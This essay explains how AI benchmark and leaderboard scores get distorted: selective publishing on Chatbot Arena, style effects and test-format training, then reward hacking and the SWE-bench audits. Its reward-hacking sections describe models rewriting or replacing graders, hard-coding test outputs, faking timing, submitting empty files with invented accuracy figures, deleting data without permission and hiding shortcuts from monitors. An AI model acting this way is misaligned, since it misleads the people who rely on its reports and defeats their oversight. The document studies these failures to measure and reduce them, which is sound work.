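The simplest way is to enter many versions and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, and people compare each version's answers with those of an equally good rival. Each version's expected win rate is 50%. With 1,000 votes per version, the measured win rates have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed errors averages 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the luckiest version will win about 53.2% of its votes on average.

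The gain grows much more slowly than the number of versions tried. The best of 2 versions gains an average of 0.6 standard errors, the best of 10 gains 1.5, and the best of 50 gains 2.2. Collecting four times as many votes for each version halves the standard error, and therefore the gain in score.

Retesting the winner removes the bias if the leaderboard counts only the new votes. Its next 1,000 votes will average 50%, because the luck that made it the winner has no effect on new voters. If the leaderboard pools the old and new votes, the expected figure is still 51.6% after 1,000 new votes and falls to 50.3% only after 9,000.

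Picking the best version is normal development work when the versions really differ. If their true win rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the top scorer will be about 4.5 points above the average version. Half of that lead will be real, as in the exam example, where the goal and the error varied equally. The developer should release that version, but its published score should come from new votes, or at least appear with the number of versions tried.

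### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site cannot simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength *π*:

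P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the time. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%. The lucky version that won 53.2% of votes would be rated about 22 points too high.

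### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers were testing unnamed versions privately and could choose which one to publish. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

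To find out who was doing this, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked unnamed models who made them. They traced 27 versions to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Models don't always identify their makers correctly, and Meta's count would probably have been lower in a period without a major Meta release.

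Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the difference was within the margin of error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit such chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

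The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink as new votes arrived. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case. A gain of 10 to 20 points is therefore plausible for equally good versions, and is enough to pass several close rivals. A gain of 100 points would require versions that really differed in how much voters liked them.

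### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can see what people ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, since the study's two open groups add up to 38.6%.

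The shares were unequal partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Old prompts are useful for training because people keep asking the same things. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of a Llama model.

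| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, measures the effect of training on the site's data. People often quote the 112% in discussions of private testing, but it does not measure the effect of choosing the best of many versions. LMArena adds that the figure comes from a test with an AI judge, not from human votes on the site. Singh and colleagues infer from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to the site, but this is weak evidence, because practice at answering chat prompts would hardly improve the academic knowledge that MMLU tests.

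They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. In a simulation with four models, the prompts gradually changed from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three, because its old results no longer reflected how it would have done on the new prompts.

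### What the site changed

The site now gives less weight to votes involving models that appear often, and keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after release. In its reply to the study, LMArena had suggested a threshold of 2,000 new votes. If the site pooled these with 1,000 earlier votes, the 22-point bias in the example would fall to about 7 points.

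Singh and colleagues had also asked for other changes, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and a ban on hiding scores. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contain neither measure. Developers may test as many versions as the site has room for, and can withdraw one before its rating stabilises. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

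### What voters reward

Even if every developer had only one try, the ratings would reflect what voters like, which is not always a correct or useful answer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A developer can therefore gain votes by making answers longer and adding headings and bullet points.

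The site's operators try to separate these effects. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of style to the Bradley–Terry calculation. With length alone, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that model A wins become

*β*ᴬ − *β*ᴮ + *γ* × (length of A's answer − length of B's)/(sum of the two lengths)

Each *β* is a model's strength after the adjustment, and *γ* is the advantage of a longer answer. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. After adjustments for length, headings, lists and bold type, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

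*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the analysis. Length still had by far the largest effect, but answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Flattery might win votes for similar reasons, but the study classified answers by tone, such as cheerful or critical, without checking whether they praised users or agreed with their mistakes.

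Style adjustment can also take away credit that a model deserves. If an answer is longer because it explains each step, some voters will prefer it for the explanation, and the calculation may attribute that preference to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. The method also adjusts only for the features it includes, so developers can still gain votes through others.

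Llama 4 combined several of these problems. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the version Meta released to the public was not the one that had ranked so highly on Arena. Chen and colleagues found that the ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, dropped in the ranking after they adjusted for style and tone, so its high rating was partly due to presentation. A developer that wants a ranking before its model's public release must now confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

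### Practising the format of a test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of task a test uses, without training on any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, about the time developers began to describe this practice in their reports. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

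The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the gap on MMLU. Evaluators normally score ARC (a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The older and newer models did about equally well this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they removed the options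 from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not seem to have more knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and for GSM8K it is hard to see why anyone would, because a model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems may simply have become better at mathematics. The practice misleads mainly people who use the scores to judge which developer has the better training method or which model would be the best starting point for further training. Giving every model the same practice before the test makes that comparison fairer, but outsiders can do this only with models they can train.

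### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting can make a model look better even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models take 12 tests and luck decides which does better on each. Each model will lead on about six, so each developer can publish a table showing only the tests its own model won. Scientists can do much the same by reporting only the analyses that worked, which preregistration is meant to prevent.

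Leaderboards for particular groups of models give developers more results to choose from. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers who value first place on several lists, such as the overall ranking and a ranking of open-weight models. In the paper's model, a developer can benefit from entering a weak system that has no chance of winning the overall ranking but might win a smaller list.

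Developers can also choose among settings and harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely depending on these choices. Retesting corrects for luck but not for picking the best combination, because that combination will probably do well again. The score is misleading if customers will use a cheaper setting or different software. Publishing the settings with the score helps, and Arena does this for some entries. For example, it labels a GPT-5.5 result with both its reasoning setting and OpenAI's Codex harness. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The current rules don't mention this option.

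### Why a clean public test can still distort training

A test can lead developers to neglect useful skills even if no questions leak and every score is accurate. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks society needs, but knows only some of them. The developer cares only about the published score. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then publishes the model's score.

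Suppose users need help equally with programming and medicine, and a developer with limited resources can reach levels *a* and *b* in the two skills, where *a*² + *b*² = 1. If the public test covers only programming, the developer maximises the score by choosing *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives users an average of 0.5. Dividing the effort equally would give users 0.71 in both skills, but would lower the test score from 1 to 0.71. A teacher paid for test scores faces the same problem. Truong and colleagues proved that whenever the evaluator doesn't know about some tasks, any fixed, published set of tests can produce a worse model than the developer could have built.

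One proposed remedy is to keep the tests secret and pick one at random. If the developer thinks programming and medicine are equally likely to come up, dividing the effort equally gives the highest expected score. This works even if the evaluator has no medical test, as long as the developer believes there might be one. The loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and society's real priorities. *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on one task, and the distance is the share of weight that the beliefs put on the wrong tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 5% of the weight is on the wrong tasks, the loss is at most 0.2.

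A single random task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator would want several. But the more tasks it uses, the faster the developer learns what it tends to test. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator's tests covered only four. When the evaluator kept using the same kinds of task, the developer's training became steadily less useful to society, but when it kept adding tasks it had been missing, the harm peaked and then declined. The usual protection against contamination, which is to write new questions of the same kind, would not have been enough.

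The simulation shows how a developer would respond to secret tests if its assumptions held, but it includes no evidence of how real companies respond. Companies also care about paying customers, who may notice poor medical advice even if no leaderboard tests it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secret tests are harder for the public to audit. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that when developers compete, ranking models by their ordinary win rate can encourage them to build similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

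## How do AI systems exploit the programs that grade them?

Developers can raise a model's score without improving the model, and a model that can run code and open files can do the same by exploiting the program that grades it. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the grader or the task setup instead of doing the task as intended.

NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended. It doesn't matter for measurement whether the model broke an explicit rule or knew it was doing anything wrong, because either way the score may no longer measure what the evaluator wanted it to. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

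### How training produces it

A classic example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups, which scored well. METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, points out that this program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that it was doing anything unintended.

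Reinforcement learning doesn't require such knowledge, because it reinforces whatever the grader accepts, whether or not the model did the task. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at some hard programming problems. The grader accepts 90% of the cheating attempts but only 10% of the rest, because honest attempts usually fail to solve the problem. In a simple version of training, each behaviour's share of the next round's attempts equals its share of this round's accepted attempts. The odds of cheating then rise ninefold each round, so cheating grows from 1% of attempts to 8%, then 45%, then 88%.

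If the problems are easier, so that 80% of honest attempts succeed, three rounds raise the share of cheating only from 1% to 1.4%. If the grader accepts cheating attempts less often than honest ones, cheating becomes rarer. Real training is more gradual, and it can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries.

The same thing can happen when the grader is a reward model. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned the creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train new models.

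A model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so METR treats cheating there as evidence of what earlier training reinforced on similar tasks. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, which gave OpenAI's o3 model information about what users wanted and what a grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, the model tended to follow the grading program, and this tendency grew stronger as training continued.

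### What the exploits look like

A model that can edit the grading files may rewrite a test that its program fails, or replace the grader with one that always reports success. METR saw o3 replace the grader on a task involving programming-contest problems and then submit trivial programs.

In another method, special-casing, the model leaves the test unchanged and writes a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also describes programs that counted how often the test had called them, so that they could give different answers to the same question.

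Other exploits depend on finding the grader's answer. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a mathematical calculation. The program found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

Models can also leave out work that the grader doesn't check. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, asked a DeepSeek model to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The DeepSeek model read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the prediction model, and submitted an empty file in place of the trained model, along with plausible but invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, the DeepSeek model described this as a sensible way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

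Reward hacking also occurs outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models acting as customer service agents to end each conversation with a link for rating their performance. A model could improve its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer was angry. In another test, a model that was short of its sales quota could reach it by recording sales that didn't qualify.

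It is sometimes unclear whether a model's behaviour is cheating. In one of METR's tasks, the model often wrote code to read the answers from the files, but the files did not contain them. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned in training.

### What METR found in 2025

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference: on RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software running the model was different.

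People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

On many tasks o3 could recognise that its behaviour was unwanted. After it had planned the timing exploit described above, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then tried adding instructions to the prompt for one of the RE-Bench tasks and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints the results:

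| Instruction added to the prompt | Share of 20 runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Solve the task in the way its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs. With samples this small, the last two instructions could have reduced cheating by more than 30 points or slightly increased it. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

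METR's overall counts may be too low because some exploits are hard to spot. METR searched a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores by hand and by having another model read the transcripts. Of the five cases found, both methods caught two, manual inspection alone caught one, and the model alone caught two.

### Tests designed to catch cheating

Cheating is hard to count because an exploit and an honest solution can get the same score. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by creating programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description. In one, the description implies that the correct result for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the description over the tests, so any pass shows that the model did not follow the instructions.

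Some tasks had one expected result changed, and others kept the original result but added a contradictory one, so no honest solution could pass. On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first kind and 54% of the second. On short programming-contest problems, it passed only 2.9% of the first kind. These rates don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where there is usually an honest solution.

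Thaman measured cheating on tasks that models could solve honestly, such as analysing logs or reconstructing damaged data. Of the 13 models he tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks. o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. He then made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat, so that an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model cheated more. The rate rose to 19.6% for o3 and to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the increase for Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant.

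Cheating also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into chains, with the sharpest rise in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so it is also the first where the model can't check its own work. Thaman argues that this makes shortcuts more attractive.

These results fit the idea that models cheat more when honest success is harder, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is responsible. To test whether it is, Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3. The two models have the same architecture and learned from the same text in their initial training. DeepSeek then refined V3 mainly with example answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. However, reinforcement learning is not the only difference between the models, because their later training was entirely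 different.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model's rate of cheating was higher than the earlier model's, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others, as we would expect if models learn to cheat mainly on the kinds of task they train on. Some of the earlier models were not capable enough to complete the more complicated tasks even by cheating, which may explain part of the increase.

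### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also found more cheating among stronger models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming projects, more capable models cheated less.

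Thaman's results suggest that whether a model cheats depends less on its capability than on how developers train it. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but Opus never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is only about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

A model that rarely cheats on one benchmark may still cheat often on another, and so may its successor. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. More capable models seem to use more sophisticated exploits, though they don't always cheat more often.

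OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that a model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. In simulations of programming work inside OpenAI, it more often took serious actions that users would object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and invent research results. The company says these behaviours remained rare and suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. It has since released newer models, and these rates may not apply to them.

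A lower rate of cheating in a later system card is good news only if the developer can still detect cheating as well as before. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see. If later models show much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Using a monitor, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suggests treating test results affected by such reasoning much like results from a contaminated benchmark.

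### Three time horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how cheating can make a measurement almost useless. When METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

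The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose a model makes 10 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 2 honestly, fails 3 and cheats on 5. Its success rate is 20% if we count cheating as failure, 40% if we exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if we count cheating as success. The 50% time horizon is therefore below the length of these tasks under the first two methods and above it under the third.

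METR normally counts cheating as failure. That would be accurate if the model could not have solved any of the tasks on which it cheated, but it may have been able to solve some of them. Counting cheating as success instead assumes that the model could have solved them all.

Dropping the runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in them as in the others. If it cheats more when a task is hard, as the models in Thaman's study did, the remaining runs are on easier tasks on average and the estimate is too high. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps to explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

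Any exploit that METR missed would count as a success under all three methods, so even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too high. The two larger figures are well above 16 hours, and METR had already warned that its measurements were unreliable beyond that point. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

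### An audit of ten benchmarks

Evaluators can look for loopholes before models exploit them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that uses an AI programming agent to automate this search. It works out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for flaws, and then tries to get the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks. It must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

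Researchers applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering programming, web browsing, desktop software and other work. It reported 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of them. Some benchmarks stored the answers where the model could access them. In others, the grader ran in the same environment as the model or accepted results that the model could alter. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough to make all of the benchmark's scores meaningless.

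The audit shows that high scores are possible without doing the work, but it doesn't show how often models have obtained them that way, because BenchJack is told to look for exploits and an ordinary model is told to do the task. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a high score on one of these benchmarks reflects ability unless they have checked how the model got it.

### What reduces reward hacking

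Making graders harder to exploit greatly reduces cheating. When Thaman restricted access to files, randomised intermediate results and made the checks stricter, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that models completed stayed at about 83%. The most effective single change, better protection of the grader, reduced cheating by only 41.5%.

Patching works less well if the benchmark's basic design is insecure. After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed. But when Wang and colleagues ran it again, it found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had better designs, for example keeping the model separate from the grader. Repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the exploitable share to below 10% on all four, and on two of them BenchJack found no exploitable tasks at all.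 A different attacker might still succeed, because the same AI programming agent, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs.

Separating the grader from the model can also make legitimate work harder. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it doesn't prevent a model from writing code that returns the expected answers only for the specific inputs tested. Evaluators could instead give the model some tests to practise on and grade its work with others it can't access.

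Clearer instructions sometimes reduce cheating much more than METR's experiment suggests. On one set of impossible programming tasks in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one. The strict prompt told the model to stop if a test was wrong, explain the problem and not write code just to pass it. METR's "please do not cheat" did not define cheating, and o3 may also have been less responsive to instructions than GPT-5. Even with ImpossibleBench's strict prompt, o3 cheated on 33% of the tasks.

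Models may also cheat less if they have an acceptable way to give up. On the tasks based on software bugs, Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found large reductions for models from OpenAI and xAI but little benefit for others. They also found that forbidding the particular exploit in each test reduced cheating in nearly every model but did not end it. In real use, developers often won't know in advance which exploits to forbid.

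Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model then follows its instructions when it exploits the grader, so training does not reinforce disobedience. This does not repair the grader, and Anthropic recommended it only alongside other measures. Later work has found that the protection is incomplete.

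Developers can also use another model to look for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, but only 42 to 65% on its more complicated software tasks. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, because models often explain what they are doing. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, but a monitor that relied on such explanations would have missed the rest.

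Penalising the model whenever the monitor catches it makes the monitor another grader to exploit. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety report describing a small training run at Google that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less and took a larger share of them silently. METR suggests using monitors to find exploits and then fixing the grader instead of punishing the model. Exploits that the monitor misses would still earn a reward, but training would not directly penalise the model for writing openly about its actions.

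## What happened to the SWE-bench coding tests between 2023 and 2026?

Within three years, SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, ran into most of the problems described so far. Models memorised its answers or looked them up, scores approached the maximum, and many of its graders were wrong.

Each task comes from a real bug report on GitHub. For example, a user of a Python library might report that a function ignores one of its settings. A developer fixes the bug and adds tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Researchers then give a model the bug report and the repository (the project's files) as it was before the fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests. The edited code must pass all of the developer's new tests, plus older ones that check that the rest of the software still works.

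This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, because the questions, answers and graders already exist. But the developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so they may reject other correct fixes or accept incomplete ones. The original fix is also public, so it may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it while working on the task.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python repositories. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

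### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks, but some of the remaining tasks were practically impossible. In one, a user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to make the program issue a warning worded exactly as the developers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the others for the new benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

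Scores rose partly because the new set contained a larger share of quick fixes. But they also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen the tasks in training.

For a while, Verified seemed reliable. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They were more concerned about how little of software engineering the test covered. Nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of all the tasks in under an hour each.

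### OpenAI's first audit

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, but had risen only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

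In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that were not in the report. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

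The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than Brand and Denain had estimated. If those tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django's developers had added this setting around version 4.1.

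OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the exact change to the code. GPT-5 had access to the fixes when it asked its questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

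OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held out and come from a separate group of open-source repositories, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. They also left out fixes of 10 lines or fewer and wrote extra requirements for each task to clarify what the tests would check.

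Pro seems to have been less contaminated than Verified. When OpenAI questioned models about it in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Scores on the public tasks nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because models improved and partly because they were tested under looser limits. The initial 23.3% was GPT-5's score at its medium reasoning setting, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. At its high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits. With up to 250 steps and no cost limit, it scored 41.8% at the high setting, about 16 points more, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

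OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher then examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, with five engineers on each flagged task, the number was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

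### How can a model pass 80% of a set that is 30% broken?

A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and the researcher judged broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The other 180 or so broken tasks have faults that mostly make them unfairly hard, but the model must still have passed at least 36 of them.

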